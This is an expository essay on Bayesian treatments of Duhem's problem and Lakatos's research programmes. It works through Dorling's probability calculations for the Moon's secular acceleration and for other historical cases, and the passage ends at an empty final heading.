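# Bayesian reconstructions of Lakatos's methodology of scientific research programmes

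## Duhem's problem, Lakatos's hard core and Bayes' rule

Bayesian reconstructions of Lakatos's methodology use probability theory to explain when scientists are right to keep a theory after one of its predictions has failed. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, noticed that scientists seldom respond to a failed prediction by giving up their central claims. They blame a surrounding assumption instead, and Lakatos thought they were often right to. He wrote rules for judging such behaviour but refused to base them on probabilities. The philosopher Jon Dorling, and later Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, argued that probability theory shows when the behaviour is rational.

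### What a failed prediction proves

The French physicist Pierre Duhem set out the difficulty in 1906, decades before Lakatos, mostly with examples from optics. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he analysed an experiment by Otto Wiener. F. E. Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in a ray of polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a particular arrangement of reflected beams would produce alternating light and dark bands. The predicted bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also depended on many other assumptions, including that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures how bright the light is. Henri Poincaré pointed out that anyone who used the average potential energy instead could keep Neumann's proposal without contradicting the experiment.

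The general pattern is easy to write down. Let T stand for the theory at issue, A for an auxiliary hypothesis (a further assumption that scientists need in order to derive a testable prediction from T), and E for what the experimenters actually observe. Then:

1. If T and A are both true, E does not happen.
2. E happens.
3. So T and A are not both true.

When a prediction derived from a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A fails, it follows only that T and A are not both true. Duhem's problem is that T may be false and A true, A may be false and T true, or both may be false, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one of these possibilities to another.

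Real cases involve many assumptions. Newton's laws alone imply nothing about where a planet will be next month. Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, lists some of what an astronomer has to add: the planet's mass, the number and masses of the other bodies in the solar system, and how far the Earth's atmosphere bends light on its way to the telescope. Writing a single A is therefore a simplification, which suits cases where scientists suspect one assumption and nobody seriously doubts the rest.

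Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess the seat of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel. He thought that some guesses were better than others, and he called the ability to make the better ones good sense. One of his examples was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the theory that light consists of particles by adding one correction after another. Biot gave up after Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which contradicted the particle theory as Newton and his successors had developed it. Duhem thought that Biot did not have to give up, because physicists could have built a new particle theory to fit Foucault's result if they had cared enough to try. If Biot had held out longer, his only fault would have been a lack of good sense.

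Duhem's appeal to good sense describes well how such disputes end, but it is little help to anyone in the middle of one. Duhem admitted that both camps usually claim good sense for their own side. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020) argue in *Duhem's problem revisited* that good sense provides no criterion for choosing that has an epistemic justification.

### Lakatos's hard core and protective belt

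Lakatos described a policy for placing the blame for a failed prediction, and a way of judging afterwards whether the policy had worked, but he did not try to say which assumption is false. He judged research programmes, each of which is a series of theories that share a hard core and differ in their other assumptions. The hard core is the set of central claims that scientists in the programme keep when a prediction fails. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, counted four such claims in the Newtonian programme: the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The auxiliary hypotheses make up the protective belt, which scientists change to accommodate failed predictions.

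Lakatos used "heuristic" to mean a guide to research. A programme's negative heuristic is the rule that scientists should blame failed predictions on the belt and never on the hard core. Its positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for improving the belt. Newton's plan began with one point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like sun. He knew this model was false, because his third law requires the sun to move too. He then let both bodies circle their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave the sun and planets some size, and only then let the planets pull on one another. No awkward observation prompted the early changes. Lakatos thought this explained why able scientists can reasonably set aside many failed predictions, because they already know that their current model is wrong and roughly what they will replace it with.

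Lakatos illustrated the negative heuristic with an invented story. A physicist before Einstein uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, and the planet strays from it. Instead of doubting Newton's laws, the physicist supposes that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one, calculates where it must be, and waits three years for a telescope large enough to find it. The telescope shows nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and a satellite is sent up to look for the cloud. It finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. The story continues until somebody proposes yet another hypothesis or everybody forgets about the matter. If the planet, the cloud or the field had been found, Newtonians would have celebrated a victory.

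To tell stubbornness from good science, Lakatos judged a programme by what the changes to its belt achieve. A programme is progressive if its changes lead scientists to predict new facts and some of those predictions come out right. It is degenerating if its changes only accommodate known failures, or if its new predictions keep failing. The physicist in the story proposes something checkable each time, but Lakatos also required an occasional success, though not one at every step. His favourite real success was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out, from a short stretch of the comet's path, when it would return, and it did, after both men had died. His stock example of degeneration was Marxism, whose defenders, he complained, explained rising living standards and a revolution in backward Russia only after the event.

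Lakatos at first counted a fact as new only if nobody had observed it before the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* records that he later relaxed this, so that a known fact could also count if it was not among the problems the change to the programme was meant to solve. The relaxed version fits the complaint about Marxism better, because the problem with an ad hoc hypothesis is that scientists adopt it to rescue the hard core from a failed prediction, so its agreement with the observed result is guaranteed in advance.

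### The question Lakatos left open

On Lakatos's account, scientists in a programme blame the protective belt because they have decided to keep the hard core, but a decision to go on working from a claim is not a reason to think it true. He thought the decision was a good one as long as the programme kept producing new predictions that came out right. But it can take decades to become clear whether a programme is doing so, and he insisted that there is nothing dishonest in sticking to a degenerating programme and trying to revive it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on historicist theories points out, he gave no measure of degeneration and named no point at which it becomes fatal.

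Verdicts can also go out of date quickly. In 1974 Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that the programme of explaining group differences in IQ scores by people's environment was degenerating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), that verdict stood for thirteen years, until James Flynn reported large gains in scores between generations. Heredity could not explain these gains, and the environmental programme was ahead again. Lakatos's rules allow for such reversals, so they give little guidance at the time.

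After a prediction fails, we need to know how much less to believe T and how much less to believe A. Lakatos's rules do not answer this, because they concern which programmes deserve credit, not how far to believe their claims. Lakatos saw a similar gap in Karl Popper's work. Popper held that science aims at truth, but he gave no reason to think that people who follow his rules for science get closer to it. Lakatos asked him for a "whiff of 'inductivism'", a principle connecting success in tests with likely truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lakatos seems right to object that he needed the same principle to connect a progressive record with the truth of a hard core.

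### Bayes' rule

Duhem's problem looks less hopeless if one asks how probable each assumption is instead of which one is false. Worrall, another student of Lakatos, remarks that there might be independent grounds for thinking the auxiliary hypotheses more likely to be true than T, and that a failed prediction would then be a good reason to reject T. Presumably the reverse also holds. The Bayesian approach, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, assigns numerical probabilities to the hypotheses.

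A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Bayesians require a rational person's credences to obey the rules of probability, so someone with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow should have credence 0.3 in no rain. The best-known argument for this is that a person whose credences break the rules will regard some set of bets as fair even though they would lose money on it whatever happens.

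The prior is a person's credence in a hypothesis H before learning a result E. The posterior, written P(H | E), is their credence in H after learning E, and the bar means "given". The likelihood, P(E | H), is how probable E is if H is true. People often confuse likelihoods with posteriors, but they can be very different. For example, most people with measles have a fever, but few people with a fever have measles.

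Bayes' rule connects them. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, gives it in its usual form:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

A Bayesian who learns E, and nothing else that bears on H, moves to this new credence. (Hartmann notes that the arguments for updating in this way are more controversial than the arguments for obeying the rules of probability at a single moment.) The awkward term is P(E), the probability of the result with every possibility taken into account. It is possible to get rid of it. The rule applies equally to the claim that H is false:

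P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the equation for H by the equation for not-H makes P(E) cancel:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds of a claim H, written o(H), are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the credence back. So the equation means that posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

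Suppose a shopkeeper has a stack of unmarked boxes of light bulbs. One box in ten comes from a careless factory, where 30 per cent of the bulbs fail within a month. The rest come from a better factory, where 5 per cent do. She tries a bulb from one box and it fails within the month. Her prior odds that the box came from the careless factory are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.05, or 6, so her posterior odds are 6 to 9, a credence of 0.4. She should still bet that the box came from the better factory, because that factory supplies nine times as many boxes.

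If she tries a second bulb from the same box and it fails too, the odds go up by another factor of 6, to 4, and her credence reaches 0.8. If a third bulb lasts the month, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. That brings the odds down to about 2.9 and her credence to about 0.75.

Only the ratio of the two failure rates matters. If bulbs from both factories failed 30 per cent of the time, a failure would give her no information about where the box came from. She can multiply by 6 a second time because, given the factory the box came from, one bulb's failure makes another's no more probable. If rough handling in transit could have damaged a whole box at once, the second failure would count for less.

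The shopkeeper knows both factories, an advantage scientists usually lack. The alternative to a scientific theory T is the claim that T is false, which philosophers call the catch-all because it covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. The likelihood ratio for T depends on how probable E would be on the catch-all, and that probability is often hard to estimate.

### Lakatos against probability

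Lakatos would have objected to a Bayesian reconstruction of his methodology. He used "probabilism" for the view that scientific theories cannot be proved but differ in how probable they are on the evidence, and he thought this view had collapsed. Popper had argued that under very general conditions every theory has a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. If that is right, Bayes' rule is useless for theories, because prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. Lakatos also held that the support for a theory is objective and independent of what anyone believes. People have been totally committed to absurdities, and Lakatos liked to point out that Newton himself never believed that bodies attract each other at a distance.

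Lakatos also specifically targeted the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to work out by something like pure logic how strongly a body of evidence supports a theory. Lakatos argued in 1968 that this project was itself degenerating. Carnap had begun by asking how far it is rational to believe scientific theories, but by the end, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

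The Bayesians who later took up Lakatos's problem treat a probability as a person's credence, which should obey the rules of probability and change by Bayes' rule. They were not reviving Carnap's project. Popper's zero loses most of its force against them, because a physicist who would bet on Newton's theory at some odds, however long, has a credence above zero, and the rules of probability allow this. Lakatos's complaint about belief is harder to answer, since the posterior depends on a particular person's prior.

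Several of Lakatos's students were nevertheless persuaded by Bayesianism. Hartmann names Howson and Urbach as leading Bayesian philosophers of science, and thinks Worrall is at least somewhat sympathetic. He argues that Bayesianism now meets Lakatos's own standard for a progressive programme, though he doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's 1979 solution to Duhem's problem. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), Dorling held that scientists can calculate how their credence in each hypothesis must change, even where they can compare only a conjunction of hypotheses with the evidence.

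## Dorling's calculation for the acceleration of the Moon

In 1979 Dorling applied a Bayesian calculation to an episode from the history of astronomy. Astronomers first counted the observed acceleration of the Moon as a success for Newton's theory and later, with the observation unchanged, had to count it as a failure. Dorling called the episode an almost perfect controlled experiment, because the main difference between the two cases was what astronomers thought the theory implied.

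### How a success became a failure

By the eighteenth century astronomers knew that the Moon seemed to be speeding up very slightly. After a century the effect puts it about 10 arcseconds (1/360 of a degree) ahead of where a steady speed would have put it. The lead grows with the square of the time, so after twenty centuries it is about 4,000 arcseconds, roughly twice the Moon's width in the sky. That makes a large difference when calculating where an ancient eclipse was visible.

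The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the acceleration in 1787. On average the Sun's pull slightly weakens the Earth's hold on the Moon, and more so when the Earth's orbit is more elongated. The other planets are slowly making the Earth's orbit more circular, so the Earth's hold on the Moon is tightening and the Moon is moving into a smaller, faster orbit. Laplace's result seemed to agree with the observations. The astronomers Damoiseau and Plana later took his calculation much further and got only slightly different figures.

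In 1853 the English astronomer John Couch Adams, in *On the secular variation of the moon's mean motion*, reported "not without some surprise" that Laplace's explanation was incomplete. The Sun also pulls the Moon forwards along its orbit in some parts of the month and backwards in others, and Laplace had assumed that these pulls cancel out in the long run. Adams pointed out that they do not quite cancel, because the Earth's orbit is constantly changing, so the Sun's effect just before a new moon differs slightly from its effect just after. The remainder adds up each month and reduces the acceleration. Adams calculated only the main part of the correction. With the smaller parts included, Laplace's mechanism gives about 6 arcseconds instead of 10.

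Since Laplace's mistake had gone unnoticed for 66 years, astronomers had some reason to suspect Adams's algebra as well. But *On the Secular Acceleration of the Moon's Mean Motion*, an 1862 memoir for the Royal Astronomical Society, used a different method and got results that agreed precisely with Adams's.

According to Dorling, astronomers had hailed Laplace's result as a great triumph for Newton, but they treated the missing 4 arcseconds as a minor embarrassment and blamed something other than Newton's theory. Adams, too, still credited Laplace with finding the "true cause" of the acceleration, and he wanted a better figure for calculating ancient eclipses. Many readers of Lakatos and of the historian Thomas Kuhn had taken such lopsided reactions as a sign that scientists are dogmatic. Dorling wanted to know whether a rational Bayesian would have reacted the same way.

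### The failure in numbers

T is the part of Newtonian theory that Laplace and Adams used, and it needs to be correct only to the accuracy needed to predict the motions of the Moon and planets. Dorling limited T this way because no astronomer of the time was committed to Newton's laws at, say, arbitrarily small distances.

A is the claim that influences on the Earth's rotation are too small to account for more than about 10 per cent of the Moon's observed acceleration. Astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock, so if the Earth slows down and the days get longer, the Moon travels further in each day and seems to speed up. Possible causes of such a slowdown were tidal friction (the drag of the tides on the Earth), permanent winds, the expansion of the Earth's crust as mountains form, and changes in the density of the upper atmosphere.

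E is the acceleration that astronomers actually observed.

Dorling then guessed how a typical mid-nineteenth-century astronomer would have bet before learning whether the theory matched the observation. He set the prior for T at 0.9 and the prior for A at 0.6, and treated T and A as independent, so learning whether one was true would not change the credence in the other. Since T and A could each be true or false, there were four possibilities, and he needed the probability of E in each.

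If T and A are both true, E cannot happen, because the theory gives about 6 arcseconds and nothing else adds enough to make up the difference. If A is false, another influence of unknown size is affecting the observed motion. Dorling put the chance that this influence brings the total to about the right figure at 0.05, because the total had to have the right sign and be accurate to 10 per cent. He used the same probability whether T is true or false. A rival to Newton's theory might start from something other than 6 arcseconds, but this hardly helps to predict the total when the size of the other influence is unknown.

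The last possibility is that T is false and A true, so that a rival theory of gravity has to produce the whole effect. Dorling thought few rivals could. In many of them, as in Newton's theory, the equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and he argued that such theories should not produce a long-term speeding-up. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel would produce one, but Laplace had shown for one attractive class of them that it would be vastly too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling estimated that an astronomer would have given about 2 per cent of their credence in rivals, including rivals nobody had thought of, to theories that produce an effect of roughly the right kind and size. He thought this was generous. Such a theory would still have only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the right amount, so the probability of E is 0.02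 × 0.05, or 0.001.

To find the posteriors, multiply each prior by the probability of E in that case and divide by the total of the products.

| Possibility | Prior | Probability of E | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
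| Total | 1 | | 0.02006 | 1 |

T is true in the first two rows, so its posterior is about 0.897, barely below its prior of 0.9. A is true in the first and third rows, so its posterior is about 0.003, down from 0.6.

T survives because E counts against its rivals almost as much as it counts against T. If A is true, as the astronomer thinks it is with credence 0.6, E rules out T completely and nearly all the rivals too. If A is false, E is equally probable on T and on the rivals. T therefore keeps the 0.4 of its weight that went with A being false, and the rivals keep 0.412 of theirs, so the odds between them barely change. A does much worse, because if A is true only a rare sort of rival can explain what the astronomers saw.

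The posterior of 0.003 for A covers all the influences on the Earth's rotation together, so an astronomer could be 99.7 per cent sure that some influence is large enough to matter without thinking that it is the tides. Such an astronomer would have been right to doubt A, since the tides do slow the Earth's rotation, but astronomers still had not settled the cause of the discrepancy in 1919.

### The same observation as a success

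Suppose that Laplace had been right. T and A together then entail E, so the probability of E in the first row is 1 instead of 0. The other rows stay the same. The products are now 0.54, 0.018, 0.00006 and 0.002, which add up to 0.56006. The credence in T rises to 0.558/0.56006, about 0.996, and the credence in A rises to 0.54006/0.56006, about 0.964. *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, gives matching figures from Dorling's 1979 paper.

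A rise from 0.9 to 0.996 cuts the chance that T is false from 1 in 10 to about 4 in 1,000, though it may look small. Dorling thought that the usual scale from 0 to 1 is misleading. If the probability that a hypothesis is false triples, the credence in it might fall from 0.95 to 0.85, which looks minor, or from 0.75 to 0.25, which looks dramatic. He preferred to compare odds. The success multiplies the odds on T by about 30, from 9 to 271, while the failure multiplies them by 0.97, from 9 to about 8.7.

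The success counts for so much because T now has a likely way of producing E and its rivals do not. If A is true, E is certain on T but has a probability of only 0.001 on the rivals. Averaged over whether A is true, the probability of E is 0.62 on T and about 0.021 on the rivals. In the failure, the two probabilities were 0.02 and about 0.021. Dorling's asymmetry therefore comes from comparing a result that T explains much better than its rivals with one that neither explains without some outside influence.

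Both calculations start from 0.9 and 0.6, the credences of someone who has not yet compared the theory with the observation. When Adams's paper appeared, an astronomer who had trusted Laplace had credences of something like 0.996 and 0.964, which already took account of E. Updating those credences on the failure would count E twice. The astronomer should first undo the update on the supposed success, which returns T to 0.9, and then update on the failure, which lowers it to 0.897.

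For that astronomer, then, Adams's discovery should have raised the probability that T was false from about 4 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. Dorling seems right that the observation, properly understood, was negligible evidence against Newton. But it had also stopped being strong evidence for Newton, and overlooking that would have been a mistake. In practice this may not have mattered much, because astronomers had plenty of other evidence for Newton's theory. Only seven years earlier, they had found Neptune close to the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from it.

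### Many failures and a few successes

Dorling concluded that scientists' credence in a theory could steadily increase on average even through a long succession of failures like this one, with only an occasional success. If a success multiplies the odds by 30 and a failure multiplies them by 0.97, it takes more than 110 failures to cancel one success. This assumes that each failure involves a new auxiliary hypothesis, as plausible as the first and unconnected with it. Even with that assumption, the calculation helps explain why Lakatos demanded no more than an occasional success.

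The claim holds only for failures "of this sort", as Dorling put it. A Bayesian's current credence in T is the average of the credences they might have after the next result, weighted by how probable they think each result is, so they cannot expect it to rise whatever happens. If a success would raise their credence in T from 0.9 to 0.996, some of the possible failures must lower it to well below 0.9.

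If T and A entail E, and an astronomer learns only that the prediction has failed, not what happened instead, then on Dorling's figures the failure has a probability of 0.38 if T is true and about 0.98 if it is false. The odds on T therefore drop from 9 to about 3.5, and the credence to about 0.78. Failures are most damaging when a rival's prediction comes true. If there had been no acceleration, for example, the many rivals that lead one to expect none would have gained a great deal at T's expense. The actual failure did T little damage because the astronomers knew how the Moon was moving, and hardly any of the rivals could explain it either.

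In the abstract on the online philosophy archive PhilArchive, Dorling agreed with Lakatos that a refutation may have "astonishingly little effect" on a scientist's confidence in the hard core. But *The Duhem Problem* quotes a passage from the paper in which Dorling says he means to attack the positions of Lakatos, Paul Feyerabend and some of Kuhn's followers for their "cavalier attitude to 'refutations'". He thought this attitude was rational only under stringent conditions, including that the credence in T is well above a half and that no plausible rival readily explains the awkward result. By his estimates, Newton's theory met both conditions in 1853, but he did not suppose that most theories would.

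### The general formulas

Other philosophers soon took up the subject. PhilArchive lists Michael Redhead's *A Bayesian Reconstruction of the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, which appeared in 1980 in the same journal as Dorling's paper. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher at Princeton, wrote *Take Back the Day! Jon Dorling's Bayesian Solution of the Duhem Problem* in 1993. Dorling returned to the Moon example in 1982 and replaced its numbers with two short formulas.

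The derivation starts from the odds form of Bayes' rule, with a prime to mark the odds after learning E:

o'(T) = o(T) × P(E | T) / P(E | not-T)

Each of the two likelihoods is an average over whether A is true:

P(E | T) = P(E | T, A) P(A) + P(E | T, not-A) P(not-A)

P(E | not-T) = P(E | not-T, A) P(A) + P(E | not-T, not-A) P(not-A)

Independence comes in here, since P(A) has to be the same whether or not T is true. Now let k be the probability of E when A is false, which Dorling takes to be the same on T as on its rivals. The rival ratio, r, is the probability of E when T is false and A is true, divided by k. In the Moon's case k is 0.05 and r is 0.001/0.05, or 0.02. The first term for T is zero, because T and A together rule out E. So the two lines become:

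P(E | T) = k P(not-A)

P(E | not-T) = r k P(A) + k P(not-A)

Divide the first by the second, and k cancels. Then divide the top and bottom by P(not-A), remembering that P(A)/P(not-A) is the odds of A. This gives:

o'(T) = o(T) / (1 + r o(A))

The formula for A comes out in the same way. If A is true, E can happen only if T is false, so P(E | A) = r k P(not-T). If A is false, the probability of E is simply k. Again k cancels:

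o'(A) = r P(not-T) o(A)

With Dorling's numbers, the prior odds are 9 for T and 1.5 for A. The posterior odds on T are 9/(1 + 0.02 × 1.5) = 9/1.03, or about 8.74, which gives a credence of 0.897. The posterior odds on A are 0.02 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.003, which gives a credence of about 0.003.

Because k drops out, the precision of the measurement does not change how a failure affects T and A. This surprised Dorling, who had thought in 1979 that the asymmetry depended on the exact numerical predictions of the hard sciences. If astronomers had asked only whether the effect had the right sign and order of magnitude, he would have set k at about 1/2 instead of 1/20, the chance of a rival getting the effect right would have gone up in proportion, and the posteriors would have been the same. He had also thought that T needed to start out much more probable than A, but by 1982 he considered this a minor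 factor too.

Precision does matter when the prediction succeeds, because the probability of E given T and A is then 1 however exact the prediction is, and it does not shrink along with the others. Keeping r at 0.02 and the priors at 0.9 and 0.6, the credence in T comes out as follows:

| Chance of matching E by luck (k) | T after a failure | T after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.897 | 0.972 |
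| 1/20 | 0.897 | 0.996 |
| 1/100 | 0.897 | 0.999 |

Exact predictions therefore raise confidence in a theory more when they succeed, without lowering it more when they fail in this way. Scientists in a field with vaguer predictions could still be right to keep a theory after a failure like Adams's, but they would need more successes to be as confident in it.

The cancellation also helps with an objection from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*. Astronomers had known about the Moon's acceleration since before Laplace. If they were already certain of E, then E had a probability of 1 on every hypothesis, and conditioning on it could not change the probability of any hypothesis. This is the problem of old evidence. To avoid it, Dorling asked what odds a typical non-Newtonian would have accepted on the correct size of the effect before anyone had discovered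 the effect. Mayo replied that she had no idea what those odds would be.

Nobody else is likely to know either, and the objection seems fair against 0.05 and 0.001 taken separately. For the failure, however, a Bayesian needs only their ratio, which depends on how much of their credence in rivals astronomers would have given to theories that could produce such an acceleration unaided. That is still a guess about past astronomers' opinions, but historians can at least look at which rival theories were in circulation and what their supporters could derive from them. For the success, k stays in the calculation, so the figure of 0.996, unlike 0.897, depends on those imagined odds.

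## Why the explanations offered by rival theories matter most

With k gone from the formulas, the effect of a failure like the one Adams found depends on three numbers: the prior for T, the prior for A, and the rival ratio r. By 1982 Dorling had concluded that r matters most.

### Changing the starting credences

The middle columns of the table give Dorling's results for other priors with r kept at 1/50. The last two columns give the results for the same priors with r set to 1, which means that E is as probable on the rivals when A is true as when A is false.

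| Prior for T | Prior for A | T after E (r = 1/50) | A after E (r = 1/50) | T after E (r = 1) | A after E (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 | 0.783 | 0.130 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.165 | 0.083 | 0.908 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.067 | 0.130 | 0.783 |

The bottom row is surprising because this astronomer starts out thinking A much more probable than T, yet with r at 1/50 the credence in A falls sharply and the credence in T hardly moves. Once E has happened, T and A cannot both be true, which leaves three possibilities. Before E, the astronomer gave probability 0.06 to T being true and A false, 0.36 to A being true and T false, and 0.04 to both being false. So T looked six times as likely as A to be the only false one. But E is one-fiftieth as probable if A is true and T false as in the other two cases. That cuts the 0.36 to 0.0072, so the three figures now add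 up to 0.1072, and the credence in T becomes 0.06/0.1072, or about 0.56.

The same comparison works for any priors. After E, the weight left on T is proportional to P(T) × P(not-A), and the weight left on A to r × P(not-T) × P(A). Dividing one by the other gives:

P(T | E) / P(A | E) = o(T) / (r o(A))

If r is 1/50, T ends up at least as probable as A unless the initial odds on A were more than fifty times the initial odds on T. Dorling concluded that it is a mistake to expect the most probable of several jointly refuted hypotheses to be disconfirmed least.

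The formula divides the odds on T by 1 + r o(A), whatever T's prior. If A's prior is 0.6 and r is 1/50, a theory with a prior of 0.1 drops only to 0.097. So a failed prediction can reduce the odds on a theory that hardly anybody believes by as small a factor as it did for Newton's, as long as the theory's rivals could not explain the result either, though the theory will still be improbable.

Confidence in A matters more. If an astronomer is 98 per cent sure of A, the failure halves the odds on T, and at 99 per cent the credence in T drops from 0.9 to 0.75. Dorling remarked that this drop does not look too bad, but it raises the chance that T is false from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4 and cuts the odds on T, the measure he preferred, by two-thirds. He guessed that astronomers' credences in A ran from a little under a half to about 0.99. With T at 0.9, A is less probable than T after the failure over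 that whole range, but only astronomers with real doubts about A could treat the failure as negligible.

### When a rival predicts the result

In a crucial experiment, scientists test T against a serious rival that predicts something different. If the rival's prediction comes true, most of the credence in not-T belongs to theories that lead people to expect E, and Dorling took r to be about 1. Since 1 + o(A) equals 1/P(not-A), the formulas become:

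o'(T) = P(not-A) o(T)

o'(A) = P(not-T) o(A)

The odds on T are multiplied by the prior probability that A was false. T and A now have the same role in the formulas, so the less probable one loses more credence, as most people would have guessed. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of T and 99 per cent sure of A ends up 8.3 per cent sure of T.

One of Dorling's examples comes from quantum physics. Quantum theory predicts that measurements on certain pairs of particles will be more strongly correlated than any "local hidden-variable" theory allows. In such theories, particles carry definite properties and cannot influence each other instantly. Richard Holt looked for the stronger correlations in the early 1970s and did not find them. Here T is quantum theory, and A is the claim that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough to show the correlations. If A is false, noise would have hidden them whichever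 theory was right. Holt's result was therefore certain if a local hidden-variable theory was true, and also if the apparatus was too crude, so r is exactly 1.

Dorling supposed that Holt began with a credence of 0.45 in T and 0.8 in A. The result cuts the odds on T to a fifth of their earlier value, which lowers the credence in T to 0.14. It also lowers the credence in A to 0.69, even though Holt had expected the hidden-variable theories to win. Dorling thought the remaining 31 per cent chance that the apparatus was not good enough might explain why Holt held back from publishing.

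John Clauser then ran a similar experiment and found signs of the correlations. Dorling gave Clauser's apparatus only an even chance of being sensitive enough, and allowed a 1 per cent chance that random fluctuations had produced the result. The probability of Clauser's result is therefore a little over a half on quantum theory and 0.01 on the hidden-variable theories. This multiplies the odds on T by 50.5, which raises the credence in T from 0.14 to 0.89 and lowers the credence in Holt's apparatus to below 0.1. Clauser's result outweighs Holt's, even though it was weaker and came from a less trusted apparatus, because noise can easily hide a real correlation but seldom creates one. Dorling chose the credences to make the case look as paradoxical as possible, though he suspected that they were close to the truth.

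The value of r can be much larger than 1. Suppose a rival predicts E exactly, while a false A would produce E only by luck, with probability k. Then r is roughly the rival's share of the credence in not-T, divided by k. If k is 1/20, a rival with only 5 per cent of that credence brings r up to 1. If the rival has all of it, r is 20, and on the lunar priors T drops from 0.9 to 0.225 while A rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The precision of the measurement therefore matters a great deal when a rival predicts the right number, but makes no difference when rivals can match E only by luck.

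Rivals can also do so badly that a failed prediction raises the credence in T. The short formulas assume that, once A is false, E is as probable on T as on its rivals. Dorling pointed out that this can be wrong, and that the odds on T should then change like this:

o'(T) = o(T) × P(E | T, not-A) / [P(E | not-T, not-A) + P(E | not-T, A) o(A)]

Dorling's oddest example was an experiment that Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas designed to test whether magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. If it does, an iron bar should turn slightly when magnetised. The bar turned, but the size of the effect differed from the prediction by a factor of 2. (Einstein and de Haas at first reported the value they expected, and other physicists found the discrepancy when they repeated the experiment.) Here A is the claim that no unknown cause was altering the size of the effect. Dorling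 put the odds on A at 1,000 to 1 or more, because the calculation was simple and nobody could think of anything that might have interfered.

If magnetism had nothing to do with circulating currents, however, there was hardly any reason to expect an effect of this kind. Dorling put the probability of the result at well under 1 in 1,000 on the rivals, and at close to 1 on T, given some unknown cause. If the probability on the rivals was 1 in 10,000, the odds on T rise about tenfold. Physicists did accept the result as evidence for the theory, and relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the factor of 2.

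### Marx, and Dorling's conditions

Dorling thought that physicists are often in the astronomers' position but that social scientists seldom are, because in their fields it is usually easy to find a plausible rival theory that predicts the awkward result. His main example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall over the long run under capitalism, when in fact they rose. A defender could say that workers turned out to have more power than Marx had allowed, that employers were kinder, or that capitalists had read his book and changed their behaviour. But Marx could not have predicted a revolution unless he was nearly certain that none of these things would happen, so P(A) was close to 1. Dorling also thought that Marx's rivals, taken together, made rising living standards almost certain, so r was about 1 too. If T starts at 0.9 and A at 0.99, the credence in T then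 falls to 0.083.

He judged Sigmund Freud in the same way. As Dorling tells it, Freud inferred from a patient's dream that the patient had once seen his parents having sex in a particular position, and when the parents denied it, Freud attributed the denial to repression. (Dorling names the patient as Little Hans, but the dream was that of another patient, the Wolf Man.) Honest parents would certainly deny something that had never happened, so anyone who doubted Freud should have expected the denial.

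These are Dorling's own judgements, and the one about Marx depends on which rivals he had in mind. Economists who followed Thomas Malthus also expected wages to stay close to subsistence, and a reader in the 1860s who saw them as Marx's main rivals could reasonably have set r well below 1. Dorling's diagnosis still differs from that of Lakatos, who complained that Marxists made up their excuses after the event. On Dorling's account, the failure would have done most of its damage even if the excuse had been old and respectable, because other theories needed no excuse.

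*The Duhem Problem* quotes "stringent conditions" from Dorling's 1979 paper, and the one about plausible rivals matters most in the 1982 formulas. The formulas also suggest that scientists need some real doubt about A unless r is tiny, which is easy to miss when A starts at 0.6. Dorling was attacking Lakatos's tolerance of refutations, but Lakatos also gave rivals a part, since he held that scientists should not abandon a programme until they have a better one. He was thinking, however, of a rival programme's record over many years, whereas r concerns what the rivals imply about a single result.

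### Theories nobody has thought of

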